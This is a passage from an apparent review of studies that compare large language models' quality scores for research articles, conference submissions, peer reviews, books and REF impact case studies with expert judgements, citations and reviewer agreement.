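The last factor is the ceiling that the departmental averages impose, so dividing a published correlation by it estimates how well the model's scores match the experts' scores for individual articles. Thelwall could calculate the ceilings exactly for the full set of articles because an earlier project had given him private access to the individual scores before the REF deleted them.

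However, the supposition may be false. In clinical medicine, where the ceiling is 0.226, a judge who knew every article's true score would correlate with the departmental averages at 0.226. A judge who knew only which department each article came from could give every article its department's average. Those scores would correlate with the averages at 1, but with the articles' true scores at only 0.226. A real model could fall anywhere between these two judges, and we can't tell where from its correlation with the departmental averages.

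The models do seem to benefit from recognising something about departments. In one field, GPT-4o's correlation was above the ceiling, which should be impossible for a model that responds only to the quality of each article. Thelwall and Yaghi also found that GPT-4o mini came very close to their estimated ceilings in many fields. This would mean that it ranked articles almost exactly as the assessors did, from the abstracts alone, which they call implausible. Strong departments may specialise in topics that the model scores highly, or their staff may write more confident abstracts.

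Another possible explanation is that the model has already seen the REF's departmental results, which are published online. To use them, it would have to match an abstract to a title in one part of the REF's website, identify the university that submitted the paper, and link it to that university's results in another part. Thelwall considers this unlikely, and none of the model's reports that he read mentioned an author, a journal or a university. If the model were using the published results, it would also probably do about equally well in every field.

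Scores for individual articles allow a better test. Thelwall and Mohammadi found a correlation of 0.427 between the best single set of model scores and Thelwall's own, so the model scores agree to some extent with those of at least one human reader. But Thelwall is not a specialist in those fields, and his scores might favor some of the same topics as the models' scores do.

### Clinical medicine

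The negative correlation in clinical medicine came mostly from two universities, Leicester and Warwick, which were both in Thelwall and Yaghi's sample of top and bottom departments. Thelwall, Jiang and Bath (2025), in *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT*, scored all 9,872 of the field's articles for which they had abstracts. Pearson's r with the departmental REF averages was 0.134 for GPT-4o mini (95% confidence interval 0.114 to 0.153) and 0.153 for GPT-4o. Of the 31 departments, Leicester had the highest REF average but the sixth lowest average score from GPT-4o mini, while Warwick had the second lowest REF average but the second highest average score from the model.

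Dividing 0.134 by the ceiling of 0.226 gives an article-level correlation of 0.59, and GPT-4o's figure would be 0.68. Both are surprisingly high for what had looked like the models' worst field, and well above the 0.427 that the best model reached against Thelwall's own scores, though his scores contain errors too. The models seem more likely to have gained something from recognising departments' specialities than to judge medical abstracts this well.

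Leicester's staff published most often in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, probably the two most prestigious journals in medicine, while Warwick's published most often in *eLife*, which covers biology more generally. Across the field, articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ* attracted many citations but tended to get low scores from the model.

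To find out why, Thelwall, Jiang and Bath compared the wording of abstracts that scored at least 3.6 with the wording of those that scored less:

| Word | Higher-scoring abstracts | Lower-scoring abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| we | 92.7% | 69.3% |
| mechanism | 24.7% | 12.0% |
| gene | 30.2% | 16.7% |
| patient | 27.6% | 47.4% |
| trial | 9.5% | 24.3% |

The model gave higher scores to laboratory work on genes and cells than to studies of patients. Trials with negative results tended to get the lowest scores. One of these trials found that combining a cancer drug with radiotherapy was too toxic to be worth further study. An experienced doctor might value that result because it spares other patients the same treatment.

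There are two plausible explanations. The leading medical journals require abstracts that only report the result, whereas abstracts in *eLife* sometimes say that a finding is new and important, and such claims may raise the model's scores whether or not they are justified. Or the model may give too little weight to human health, whose importance medical authors rarely spell out. When Thelwall, Jiang and Bath told the model that research directly affecting human health is particularly valuable, the correlation fell from 0.134 to 0.117. But the same prompt also told it to be "draconian" and allowed half points, so this doesn't show which explanation is right.

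The model did better with whole departments. Its average score for a department's articles had a correlation of 0.395 with the department's REF average, despite Leicester and Warwick. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.047 to 0.657, because there were only 31 departments.

### Scores from inside one department

In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt and colleagues tested models on 58 journal articles by staff of the University of Sheffield's Information School, who had put them forward as possible REF submissions. Two colleagues had reviewed each article, and the school's REF team had then agreed on one of four levels. Because all the articles came from one department, information about where they came from could not help a model tell them apart. Nobody had published the ratings, so no model could have had access to them.

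GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored every article 30 times, from the abstract, from the full text, and from the full text without its references. Gemini also scored the PDFs. All ten sets of scores correlated positively with the school's ratings, and all but one of these correlations were statistically significant. GPT-4o had the three highest correlations. With the full texts, its correlation was about 0.6 (Pearson's r), based on the scores in the paper's appendix. With 58 articles, the confidence intervals are too wide to show which model or kind of input is best.

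Even with a correlation of 0.6, the scores of articles at different quality levels overlap a lot. GPT-4o's scores from full texts averaged 3.10 for the three articles at the school's lowest level, 3.24 at the next, 3.59 at the third and about 3.7 at the top. One article at the lowest level and one at the highest both averaged 3.17. Gemini hardly distinguished between the articles, and 95% of its scores from the PDFs were 3.

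Langfeldt and colleagues also compared the reports that came with the scores. Two of them read the school's summary reviews of 15 articles alongside 45 reports from the models. The models' reports were coherent and stuck closely to originality, significance and rigour, but they were long and repetitive. ChatGPT wrote 800 words about one 180-word abstract. The reports relied on phrases from the instructions, such as "world-leading", which the human reviewers never used, and they dwelt on points that could apply to almost any study, such as small samples and limited generalisability. They also suggested improvements to the articles, although these had already been published.

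The human reviewers were more specific and more willing to be dismissive. One wrote that a study's results might be useful where it took place but were unlikely to interest anyone elsewhere. According to Gemini's report, the same article showed "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue". Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that the models treat every topic as important, as authors do, whereas academics share views about which questions in their field are worth asking. This would help explain why the models so rarely give low scores, since few authors write that their own work is of little interest.

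When ChatGPT had only the abstract, it sometimes criticised an article in its report for leaving out details that were in the full text, but its scores were about as good as when it had the whole article. The quality of a report is therefore poor evidence of whether its score is right.

### A much weaker result in biomedicine

The least encouraging evidence comes from *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It used ratings from H1 Connect, a service where biomedical researchers recommend published articles and rate them as good, very good or exceptional. Models had to predict the ratings of 15,000 articles from their titles and abstracts. Each article had exactly one recommendation, and there were 5,000 articles at each rating. In an easier task, the models had to distinguish articles that at least three experts had recommended from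 articles in the same journal issues that nobody had recommended.

These are the shares of correct answers on the articles set aside for testing:

| Method | Recommended or not | Good, very good or exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 53% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini, no examples | 65% | 36% |
| GPT-5, no examples | 69% | 39% |
| GPT-5, best result with six examples | 72% | 41% |
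| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 84% | 46% |

On the three-way rating, the models without fine-tuning did little better than chance. The group's 2025 pilot had found the same, with the kappa of 0.059 that Thelwall and Mohammadi quote. When the three ratings are equally common, a guess is right a third of the time whatever the guesser's habits, so

kappa = (accuracy − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3).

A kappa of 0.059 therefore means that about 37% of the answers were right. GPT-5's best result corresponds to a kappa of about 0.11, and the fine-tuned model's to about 0.19.

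The kappa of 0.059 and the REF correlations can both be right, because kappa and rho can differ enormously for the same scores. Suppose a model scores equal numbers of good, very good and exceptional articles, and calls the good ones very good and all the others exceptional. Only a third of its answers are right, and kappa is 0. But it never puts a worse article above a better one, and rho is 0.87. Some of the models had scale problems of this kind. Llama 3.3 rated nearly everything very good, which guarantees a kappa close to zero.

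The choice of statistic can't fully explain the result, though. Fine-tuning teaches a model how often experts use each rating, which removes most of the error from rating too generously or avoiding extreme ratings, but the fine-tuned model was still wrong more than half the time.

The design of the test probably explains some of the rest. The three-way task included only articles that an expert had recommended, so the range of quality was narrow. Each rating came from a single person, and *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (Bornmann, 2014) found rather low agreement between experts on the same service, then called F1000Prime. Wu and colleagues also set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so averaging repeated scores would have made no difference.

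The easier task produced a much better result, which shows that fine-tuning can help a lot when models have thousands of past decisions to learn from. PubMedBERT, a much smaller model trained on biomedical abstracts, reached 81% after fine-tuning, only slightly less than GPT-4o mini. Because the two groups of articles came from the same journal issues, the models could not succeed simply by recognising prestigious journals. But an article without a recommendation isn't necessarily bad, as the experts may simply not have noticed it. Perhaps much of what the models learned was which topics the service's experts like to recommend.

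The models' ratings also agreed somewhat with citations. In the three-way task, GPT-5's ratings followed citation rates more closely than the experts' ratings did. Wu and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that either experts or citations are a good standard for such fine distinctions.

### Fields that disagree about what is good

In some fields, such as sociology, a model has no single standard to match, because members of rival schools may think poorly of each other's work. Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2026), in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, asked whether ChatGPT might favour one school over another. They collected up to 100 articles from each school in eight opposing pairs and had ChatGPT score them in roles such as a follower of the article's own school, an opponent of it, or a neutral judge. ChatGPT gave articles the highest scores when it played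 a follower of their school.

This test looked for favouritism and had no expert scores for comparison, so it doesn't show how accurate the model's scores are. It does show that a sentence in the prompt about the assessor's outlook can change which articles score higher. A funder could unintentionally push a field towards one school of thought if its instructions described good research in that school's terms. The risk probably extends beyond sociology. Langfeldt and colleagues cite a study of tourism research by Nunkoo and Thelwall (2025) as evidence that models may be biased for or against particular methods or topics.

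### One research group

Mike Thelwall is an author of every study in this section that used REF scores or the REF's scale, and of all the publications, about 25, listed on his project's web page, *Using Large Language Models to score journal articles for quality*. Most of these publications share a prompt, a program for extracting the scores and a source of articles, so a flaw in any of these could affect many of the results. Thelwall discloses that a $2,000 research grant from OpenAI paid for most of the GPT-4o queries in the 107,212-article study.

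This is not a reason to dismiss the work, because Thelwall has published results that count against his own method, including the correlation above the ceiling, and his group found and then explained the anomaly in clinical medicine. Three of the departmental study's four authors work at a research institute in Oslo, although the study used Thelwall's prompts, and the articles and ratings came from his university.

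Wu and colleagues are the only fully independent group among these studies, and their results are the weakest. They used a different source of ratings, a different measure of success, and single answers instead of averages, so their study is not a replication of the REF work and can't refute it. A true replication would be fairly easy, because the REF's list of articles and departmental results are public and Thelwall's queries to the two models cost about $3,000. But other researchers could only estimate the ceilings.

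## How well do they match reviewers on submitted papers, and can they judge the reviews themselves?

Submitted papers allow a more direct test than REF articles, because each paper has its own expert scores. Many machine learning conferences review papers on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read the reviews and scores. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes them for rejected papers too, so its submissions cover a wider range of quality than published articles do. Several reviewers score each paper, so researchers can measure directly how well reviewers agree with one another.

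Because the scores and decisions are public, a model may have read them during its training. Some of the expert scores may also have come from AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites detection software that classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. Most of the evidence comes from one field, machine learning.

### Three platforms, three results

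Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes*, went beyond machine learning. They took 250 submissions each from F1000Research, a platform that publishes papers first and reviews them afterwards, the journal SciPost Physics, and ICLR's 2017 conference. GPT-4o mini scored every paper 30 times, following each platform's own criteria, and they compared the averages with the reviewers' average scores. They also tried a prompt that asked for the score at the end of the report. These are the rank correlations when the model had only the title and abstract:

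| Platform and quality scored | Usual prompt | Score requested last |
|---|---|---|
| F1000Research, recommendation | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| ICLR 2017, overall score | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| SciPost Physics, validity | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| SciPost Physics, originality | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| SciPost Physics, significance | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| SciPost Physics, clarity | 0.08 | 0.05 |

F1000Research's reviewers choose between "Approved", "Approved with Reservations" and "Not Approved". The model almost always chose the middle option. Even with the full texts, its 30 answers averaged exactly the middle value for 244 of the 250 papers, and rho was only 0.09. This three-way choice therefore doesn't work with this model, but a finer scale might have produced a better ranking.

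The model scored the ICLR papers far too high, averaging 8.04 against the reviewers' 5.66, but it ranked them moderately well. Giving it the full text raised rho from 0.38 to 0.46, whereas in the earlier ICLR test that Thelwall cites, full texts made the ranking worse. The correlation would probably be lower for a real batch of submissions, because Thelwall and Yaghi chose roughly equal numbers of papers at most score levels, which gave their sample more very weak and very strong papers than a conference normally receives.

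The low SciPost figure for clarity makes sense, since a clear abstract can introduce a muddled article, and the model did better on clarity when it had the source files of 104 of the papers. Oddly, it did worse with those files on validity, the quality for which a reader would most need the full text. Thelwall and Yaghi suspect that the mathematics or the typesetting code caused this. They also warn that reviewers' scores for the four qualities rise and fall together, so a correlation with "originality" may only reflect a general impression of the paper.

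A later study, *ChatGPT estimates of the quality of published conference papers* (Thelwall, 2026), covers conferences in more fields but has no reviewers' scores. ChatGPT scored papers from 2020 in 23 fields where conferences matter, based on their titles and abstracts. Its scores correlated positively with citation rates in every field. Expert rankings of the conferences matched average citation rates slightly better than they matched ChatGPT's average scores, but the experts had taken citations into account.

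### Scores that bunch together

Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, compared human reviewers and models on 400 papers from OpenReview. For each year from 2021 to 2024, they chose 25 accepted and 25 rejected papers from ICLR and the same number from NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed every paper, with instructions to be rigorous. The human reviewers' average scores ranged from about 1 to 9 out of 10, while the models' scores mostly fell between 3 and 7. Human reviewers gave accepted papers significantly higher scores than rejected ones at all eight conferences, but the models did so in only 9 of 24 tests.

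With only 25 accepted and 25 rejected papers, a test can easily miss a real difference. The AUC is more informative. It is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Dividing each published test statistic by 625, the number of possible pairs, gives the AUC. The average is 0.87 for the reviewers. The models were slightly better than chance, with averages of 0.63 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 0.59 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.57 for GPT-4o mini.

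Bunching doesn't fully explain this. At NeurIPS, both Gemini models' scores were more spread out than the reviewers' averages but still separated accepted from rejected papers poorly. Bonifazi and colleagues call GPT-4o mini the most human-like of the three models because its scores were closest to the reviewers' overall, but it was the worst at telling accepted papers from rejected ones.

Much newer models bunch their scores even more. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested twenty models released between February and November 2026 on papers that ICLR 2027 was still considering, so no model could have known the decisions. ICLR now uses a four-point scale, from 1 for clear rejection to 4 for clear acceptance. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72 reviews of the same papers. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave a 2 to 23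 of 24 papers. GPT-6.1 Sol also gave a 1 or a 2 to 16 of 20 award-winning papers that it did not recognise.

Guo also asked each model to estimate the paper's percentile among all submissions, and these estimates showed an ability to rank papers that the ratings did not. On a set of ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, the two GPT models' ratings had AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing, while their percentiles had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.72.

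The ratings also change between versions of the same model. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave 62% a 3 or a 4. Opus 5.5, released in September, gave only 10% of the same papers a 3 or a 4, and moved none from the reject side to the accept side. Telling both versions that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers did not close the gap. The two versions still ranked papers in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between their percentiles on another 57 papers. A cut-off that works with one version may therefore be badly wrong for a version released a few months later, even if the two rank papers similarly.

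### As good as one more reviewer?

Researchers have begun to publish how well a model's scores correlate with reviewers' scores, and how well reviewers' scores correlate with each other, on the same papers. Comparing the two correlations shows whether the model is about as good a judge as one extra reviewer.

Jiang and Ng, in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, describe a reviewing tool that searches for related work, reads it, and scores a paper on seven qualities, including originality and clarity. They used 150 ICLR 2025 papers to find the best weights for combining these scores, and tested the combined score on 147 others. Guo ran the same kind of test on three of the newest models, using ICLR 2027 papers.

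| Source | Papers | Model | Model with reviewers | Reviewer with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Ng | 147, ICLR 2025 | Their own tool | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Guo | 119, ICLR 2027 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Guo | 119, ICLR 2027 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Guo | 99, ICLR 2027 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

All the figures are rank correlations. They can be compared across a row but not down a whole column, because Jiang and Ng compared each score with a single reviewer's, while Guo compared it with the average of two reviewers' scores, which is less noisy.

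In all four rows the model does at least as well as a human reviewer. Guo's models appear to do better, with leads of 0.17 to 0.21, but all three 95% confidence intervals just include zero. The leads were about the same when Guo reduced the models' percentiles to four levels, like the reviewers' scale, so the finer scale doesn't explain them. With four levels, the interval for Opus 5.5 excluded zero.

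The reviewers' agreement in the 2025 row is unusually high. *DeepInstructor* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.18 across 112,001 pairs of reviewers, and more than half of the papers in that data had scores at least four points apart. The difference may arise because Guo used the scores that reviewers gave before any discussion, whereas ICLR's reviewers can revise their scores after reading the authors' reply and one another's reviews, which would bring the scores closer together. The tool's 0.42 therefore doesn't show that it is a better judge than GPT-6 Astra with 0.32.

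When reviewers agree this little, matching one of them is also not a great achievement. Across all 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions with three reviews, one reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two. If all reviewers are equally reliable and their disagreements are random, any two of them correlate at about 0.15. A perfect judge's scores would then correlate at √(0.30/1.15), or 0.51, with the average of two reviewers. Dividing by this maximum raises GPT-6.1 Sol's correlation from 0.31 to 0.61 and Opus 5.5's from 0.44 to 0.86. These estimates are rough, because the samples are small and the disagreements surely aren't all random, but they suggest that the best models of late 2026 rank machine learning papers considerably better than a single reviewer does.

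Weaker models do much worse. In *Paper Circle* (2026), open-weight models scored 50 papers from ICLR 2024, and their correlations with the reviewers' scores were generally below 0.25. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared three models on 50 ICLR papers. One had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the reviewers' average score and another had −0.02, so one model's result is a poor predictor of another's.

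A correlation can also come largely from telling clearly good papers from clearly bad ones, which is easy. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), scores from a system called AI Reviewer had rank correlations of 0.33, 0.42 and 0.45 with human scores at three conferences. Among only the accepted or only the rejected papers at each conference, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.51, and four of the six were below 0.3. This is another case of range restriction, and it affects the borderline papers, which are the ones a conference most needs help with.

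Models also agree with one another far more than they agree with people. Baumann and colleagues ran reviewing programs based on GPT-5.1 and Claude on 60 ICLR 2026 papers. The AI reviewers' scores correlated with one another at 0.49 but with human scores at 0.15 (Pearson's r). The models probably share many of the same errors, so a panel of three would be less reliable than a panel of three equally accurate judges who erred independently.

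The AAAI conference gave every main-track submission for its 2026 meeting an AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) evaluates these reviews mainly through a survey of authors and committee members, and does not provide figures like those above. Authors found the AI reviews more thorough than the human ones. Of all respondents, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.

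### Predicting acceptance is a different task

Some studies test whether a model can predict which papers a conference will accept. The accuracy of these predictions is easier to explain than a correlation but harder to interpret. If a conference accepts 30% of its submissions, a program that rejects everything is right 70% of the time. A model that ranks papers well can also have poor accuracy because its cut-off for acceptance is too high or too low, as the two versions of Claude Opus show. The AUC avoids both problems because it depends only on how the model ranks the papers.

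Comparing a model's AUC with a reviewer's is still unfair to the model, because the reviewer's score helped determine the decision. Jiang and Ng make this point about their own results, where one reviewer's score had an AUC of 0.84 and the tool's had 0.75.

Baumann and colleagues found a similar gap in the reviews that ICLR 2026 actually received. For 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review, the average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710. Here, both kinds of score could influence the decision. But human reviews were about four times as common, so the human average usually came from more reviews and was less noisy. Reviewers who used a chatbot to write the text may also have chosen the score themselves. So the comparison is weak evidence of how well a model would have scored the papers.

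A fairer comparison uses a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two separate committees judged some of the same papers, which makes it possible to measure how well one committee's decisions predict the other's. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) compares a program called the Automated Reviewer with this human standard. On papers from before the model's training data ended, the program's accuracy was 0.691, against 0.660 for humans. On later papers, which it could not have seen in training, the program scored 0.660 and humans 0.663. Neither difference was statistically significant. Having seen the older papers in training may have helped the program slightly, but it also did about as well as humans on the later ones.

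Memory is a greater risk with some recent models. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers. It named a first author for 27 of them and was right every time. The older Opus 4.6 sometimes stated in its reviews that it recognised a paper. It accepted all 11 of the decided papers it claimed to recognise, when about five acceptances would be expected from its record on similar papers. At least some of its claims to recognise papers were false, because those papers first appeared months after its release.

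Accepted papers also vary in quality. ICLR selects a few for talks and most of the others for posters. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three models on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. Reviewers gave the papers chosen for talks higher scores than the posters, but none of the models reproduced this difference. The OpenAI and Claude models' scores were fairly close to the reviewers' for rejected papers and posters, but lower for the papers chosen for talks.

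Before ICLR's 2027 decisions, scheduled for 16 December 2026, Guo registered a plan to test whether the models' percentiles predict acceptance as accurately as one reviewer's initial score does, and whether they improve the prediction when the average of all the reviewers' scores is already known. The second question matters more to a conference that already has human reviews.

### Conference abstracts at a children's hospital

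In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026) tested models on much shorter documents from outside computing. Fourteen senior researchers at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio divided up 160 abstracts for a research meeting, and two of them scored each abstract from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the abstracts with the same rubric, ten at a time. Grading in batches lowered the models' scores and brought them closer to the reviewers', perhaps because the models could compare abstracts.

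The table shows the intraclass correlations between each model and the reviewers. The composite is the average of the seven criteria.

| Criterion | ChatGPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Overall impression | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Clarity | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Objective | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Results | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
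| Potential to engage an audience | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Applicability beyond the field | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

These figures overstate how well one scorer agrees with another, because Liu and colleagues used a version of the intraclass correlation that estimates the reliability of the average of several scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a value of 0.50 corresponds to 0.33 for a single score if two scores were averaged, or 0.25 if three were.

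The models did best on criteria that a reader can check in the text, such as whether the abstract states its results clearly. They did worst on impact, engagement and applicability, which require guessing how other people will respond. The reviewers also agreed least with each other on those criteria. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.151 to 0.553, and many were grading work outside their speciality. The reference scores for impact may be too noisy for any judge to match, although noise can't explain why Gemini did so much worse than Claude on the same abstracts.

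The three models agreed well with one another (0.59 to 0.87). Each graded all 160 abstracts within ten minutes for less than a dollar. Liu and colleagues estimate that the reviewers spent about 16 hours on the task.

### Can models judge the reviews?

Editors would like to know which reviewers write useful reviews, but it is hard to test how well a model judges reviews because there are few reliable scores to compare it with. Journals and conferences seldom score reviews, and people who are asked to do so are easily swayed. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) cites an experiment in which a review's length and the score it gave the paper strongly influenced people's ratings of its quality.

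Language models are poor judges of a review's overall quality. In *RottenReviews*, Ebrahimi, Sadeghian and colleagues had experts rate reviews on 12 aspects and on overall quality, and compared their ratings with those of language models. The models agreed with the experts only to a limited extent, even after fine-tuning. Simpler statistical models, trained on features that a program can measure directly, predicted the experts' overall ratings better.

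*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) had more success with a measure that uses language models for only part of the work. It is the average of six quantities, adjusted to a common scale:

- the length of the review
- the number of separate points it makes
- the number of requests to the authors
- the number of explicit references to parts of the paper
- a score for actionability, or whether the authors could act on the comments
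- a score for grounding, or whether the comments refer to something specific in the paper

Language models count the separate points and assign the last two scores. For 100 reviews from NeurIPS 2023 and ICLR 2024, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.6 with the overall ratings from *RottenReviews*. Three specialists in language technology then rated the same reviews under new guidelines, because attempts to reuse the original ones had produced low agreement between raters. The correlations with the specialists' ratings were between 0.5 and 0.8.

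A correlation of 0.6 or more is high for this field, but review length may account for part of it. The measure gives higher scores to long reviews with many points. If people also overrate long reviews, the two sets of scores will correlate whether or not the longer reviews are better.

Models do moderately well on narrower questions. *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (2025) provides human labels of actionability, grounding, helpfulness and verifiability for 1,430 individual review comments. A small Llama model fine-tuned on data from this project reached a weighted kappa of 0.51 with human scores for actionability and 0.53 for grounding. Actionability and grounding depend largely on a comment's wording, so a model can judge them without knowing whether the criticism is right.

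Judging whether a review is correct is harder, since the model has to understand the paper as well as the review. *ReviewScore* (2025) tested whether models could identify misinformed points, such as a criticism that rests on a false statement about the paper. The models agreed moderately with graduate students' judgments and sometimes misunderstood the text or reasoned badly. Agreement was significantly higher when the criticism was first broken into premises and the model checked each one. For example, "the evaluation is unconvincing because it uses only one dataset" contains a factual premise that a model can look up and a judgment that one dataset is not enough.

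A reviewer's stated confidence cannot replace such checks. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) used a language model to rate 4,334 reviews on whether they supported their claims, whether the claims were correct and how completely they covered the paper. The rank correlations between these ratings and the reviewers' own confidence were 0.02, 0.15 and −0.05. The ratings also had very little relation to review length, so this model, at least, was not simply rating longer reviews higher.

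In 2024, ICLR used a language model to send reviewers suggestions on thousands of randomly chosen reviews for its 2025 conference. According to ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025), 26.6% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. Making suggestions requires much less accuracy than scoring reviewers, because a person reads each suggestion and can ignore the bad ones.

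## How well do they match experts on books, impact case studies and research environment statements?

Academics and librarians also judge documents that are longer than articles or serve a different purpose. An academic book takes far longer to read than an article, and a librarian may have to decide on a publisher's whole collection at once. The REF assesses impact case studies, which are five-page accounts of how research has benefited people outside universities, and research environment statements, which describe a department's strategy, staff, funding and facilities. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, cite a median of 85 hours' work for each impact assessor in the 2014 round, and expect environment statements to be harder to assess because they are longer and contain more data.

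### Books

In *Estimating the quality of academic books from their descriptions with ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Cox (2025) had GPT-4o mini score 9,830 books from 2019 in the social sciences, arts and humanities. The model scored each book five times against the REF's criteria for research, using only the book's title and description, which was usually the publisher's blurb. They knew of no large set of books with expert scores, so they compared the model's average scores with the logarithms of citation counts.

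| Books | Number | Pearson's r with citations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences | 4,112 | 0.377 | 0.351 to 0.403 |
| Arts and humanities | 4,041 | 0.358 | 0.331 to 0.385 |
| Both | 1,677 | 0.383 | 0.341 to 0.423 |

These correlations don't measure agreement with experts. They show that two indicators, both probably weak, tend to favour the same books.

The results may show even less about research quality, because the sample mixed research monographs with textbooks, short introductions and edited collections. Descriptions of low-scoring books often contained words such as "you", "exam", "tip" and "concise". Textbooks deserve low scores under the REF's criteria, which reward new research, and they also tended to have fewer citations. Thelwall and Cox did not sort the books by type, and accept that differences between types could explain the whole correlation.

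In the social sciences, the model did not give noticeably higher scores to books whose blurbs advertised them with words like "innovative" and "novel", although its instructions asked it to consider originality. Those books did have more citations than others.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-assisted evaluation of scholarly monographs*, had ChatGPT-4o score the abstracts of 2,248 sociology monographs on 40 qualities, such as coherence. They too compared the scores with citations and online attention rather than expert judgements, so how well a model matches experts on books remains an open question.

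### Impact case studies

Every REF case study has the same parts: a 100-word summary, 500 words on the underlying research, references to that research, 750 words on the impact, and sources that corroborate it. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT*, gave GPT-4o mini different combinations of these parts for 6,220 case studies. The REF destroyed the individual scores, as it did for articles, so the study used each department's average impact score as the reference.

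| Text given to the model | Pearson's r | Model's average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.235 | 3.455 | 0.413 |
| Title and summary | 0.337 | 3.852 | 0.304 |
| Title, summary and details of the impact | 0.140 | 3.993 | 0.073 |
| The same, with the underlying research | 0.147 | 3.996 | 0.050 |
| Whole case study | 0.175 | 3.996 | 0.048 |

The assessors' average was 3.24. When the model had the whole case study, it gave 4* all five times in 99% of cases. Kousha and Thelwall conclude from the short version's success that the model makes an intelligent guess instead of a full assessment. They may be right, but the last column suggests that the longer versions also did badly because the model scored nearly every case study at the top of the scale, which left almost no differences in score to correlate with anything.

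Kousha and Thelwall tried to make the model give lower scores by describing it as "a very strict academic expert", rewording the star levels to sound more demanding and allowing half points. This raised the correlation only from 0.337 to 0.349, and averaging 30 runs instead of five raised it to 0.356. To save money, they tried the stricter prompts only with the title and summary, so we don't know whether strictness would have helped with the full text, where the bunching was worst.

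With the strict prompt and 30 runs, correlations within fields ranged from 0.18 in economics to 0.56 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience. The model's average score also varied by field, from 3.35 in music, drama and film to 3.98 in clinical medicine. Across the 34 fields, these averages had a correlation of only 0.469 with the assessors' averages, so comparing raw scores between fields is as unreliable here as it is for articles.

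The model's reasons were often weak. Kousha and Thelwall read a random 100 of its reports and found that when it awarded 3*, it usually cited limited reach or a lack of transformative effect. In one report, it faulted research on surgery for not transforming sectors beyond health. In others, it awarded 3* without any specific criticism. In some, it cited missing evidence. *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT*, Research Impact Canada's commentary on the study, calls this curious because the model had only the summary and the evidence is elsewhere in the document.

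### Scoring one section at a time

*Scoring structured academic documents with large language models* (Thelwall, Kousha and He, 2026) repeated the exercise with five open-weight models and 6,010 case studies. Full texts again worked only moderately well, and Llama 4 Scout failed to score most of the longest ones. The best method was to give Gemma 3 27B the summary and the details of the impact and average five of its scores, which produced a rank correlation of 0.37 with the departmental averages.

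That is almost the same as GPT-4o mini's 0.356, but it came from a different input. Adding the details of the impact more than halved GPT-4o mini's correlation, whereas Gemma's correlation was highest with them included. The details therefore seem to contain useful information, and they probably lowered GPT-4o mini's correlation at least partly because it tended to give everything 4*.

Thelwall, Kousha and He also had the models score each section alone. Four of the five models, all but Magistral Small, did better than guessing from every section, including the list of references and the list of corroborating sources. This doesn't require a strong correlation, since with 6,010 case studies a correlation of about 0.03 is statistically significant. Still, a list of academic references contains almost no information about whether anyone outside a university benefited.

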